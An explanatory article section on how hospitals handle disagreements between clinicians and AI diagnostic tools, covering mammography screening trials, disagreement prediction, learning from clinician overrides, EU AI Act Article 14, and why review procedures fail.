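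Dismissing disagreements between human readers also carries a risk. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that, in a programme with two readers, women whose scans a panel had discussed and dismissed were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared. AI can help a programme overall even if people dismiss some correct flags. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women in which cancer appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it.

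### Predicting disagreements

Reviewing every divergence takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to pick out the important ones automatically. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design for a chest X-ray tool at a hospital in Vietnam. One model reads the X-ray, another predicts whether the radiologist will disagree with each finding, and a third estimates how trustworthy the finding is. The system also ranks findings by urgency.

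If the system predicts a disagreement about an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist must answer yes or no to whether it is present before she can submit her report. The screen doesn't show her the AI's conclusion. If she then disagrees with a trustworthy AI result on that finding, the system automatically requests a second opinion. The second reader sees a neutral question, such as "Does this patient have a collapsed lung?", but not the radiologist's or the AI's answer.

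The neutral question is a good idea that any hospital could adopt without the rest of the system. Predicting disagreements is harder to get right. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 6.5% of findings on average. Sanchez and colleagues assumed a model that would catch 80% of disagreements and wrongly predict disagreement in 3% of the other cases. At those rates, about a third of the disagreements it predicted would be false alarms. They estimated that the system would reduce radiologists' work by 4.8%, but their simulation used guesses for how long each task takes. One radiologist had labelled more than 99% of the X-rays, so a model trained on them would mostly learn that person's habits.

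### Learning from overrides

Another approach uses overrides to improve the AI. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that treating each override as a correction and recommending the rejected option less often can make a good system worse, because an override may reflect the clinician's limits instead of a bad recommendation.

Their example is a drug for heart failure that guidelines recommend. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override the recommendation because they aren't confident about starting the drug, a simple learning system will conclude that the advice is bad and stop giving it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. The better response is to help the clinicians prescribe it. They distinguish five reasons for an override:

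| Reason for the override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the AI doesn't | The patient has stopped taking a medicine | The information the AI receives |
| She disagrees on the same facts | The patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The recommendation |
| She agrees but can't act now | There is no time to explain the drug | Nothing in the AI |
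| A local rule takes priority | A cardiologist has to approve it | The AI's record of local rules |
| She lacks skill or confidence | She has never started this drug | Her training or support |

Their model gives more weight to the choices of skilled clinicians. If the recommendation is better than the clinician's alternative by an amount *d*, the chance that she overrides it is:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*β* × *d*))

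*β* measures how well a clinician can tell the options apart, and it rises with skill. If *d* is 1, a clinician with a *β* of 3 overrides good advice about 5% of the time, and one with a *β* of 0.2 does so 45% of the time. An override by the more skilled clinician is therefore much stronger evidence against the advice. But even a clinician who couldn't tell the options apart would override only half the time, so this formula alone can't explain 35 overrides out of 50. The system has to estimate separately which clinicians lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

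That estimate is the riskiest part. Clinicians don't label their overrides as a lack of skill, so the system has to infer it from patterns. It could easily misclassify a doctor who is right against the majority as unskilled. Singh and colleagues want to use patients' outcomes to distinguish the two, which is sensible but slow. They work at a company that has used these ideas with clinicians, and they haven't yet published a test of whether the method works.

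When a clinician accepts 95% of an AI system's recommendations without much thought, the acceptance rate provides almost no evidence about whether the recommendations are good.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their output, and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use a system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it.

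Article 14 requires less than the five steps. It doesn't require a doctor to read a scan before seeing the AI's result, give a reason for an override or ask a colleague. It requires a second person only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

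None of this applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A head-CT tool that a hospital buys in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, although separate provisions apply to systems meant for public authorities.

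### How procedures fail

Someone has to read the log for it to be useful, and this may take longer than managers expect. GEMINI's reviewers dismissed 1,290 flags in about seven months at one screening service, which would take 43 hours to read at two minutes each. It would be more realistic to read a random sample every month, along with every dismissed flag on a patient who later turned out to be ill. A named person should have the time to do this and the authority to change the threshold or retrain staff.

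Recorded reasons can become meaningless too. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Someone who has to justify dozens of overrides a day will soon learn which answer clears the screen fastest. A hospital can catch some meaningless answers by looking for reasons that can't be true, such as "no change since the last scan" for a patient who has never had one. Speed alone is a poor test, because the reviewers in GEMINI spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged mammograms and still found three of the 11 extra cancers among those.

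The second person's view may also not be independent. In Scotland, the second reader of a mammogram can choose to look at the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The researchers found no measurable harm to patients, but they couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and they had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings.

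In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers saw the marks of a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI. They missed the cancer in 32 of 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, but in only 13 of 316 where the first reader had marked it. Part of that gap must be because some cancers are hard for anyone to see, but an unmarked image may also have reassured the second readers.

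The second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a radiologist. They also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was a person or an AI (19.1% compared with 13.6%). So if a hospital can't hide the first opinion, it should at least say whether it came from a person or an AI. But if the opinion is hidden completely, the second reader might never look closely at the disputed spot. She could instead read the unmarked scan, save her answer, and only then see what the radiologist and the software had concluded.
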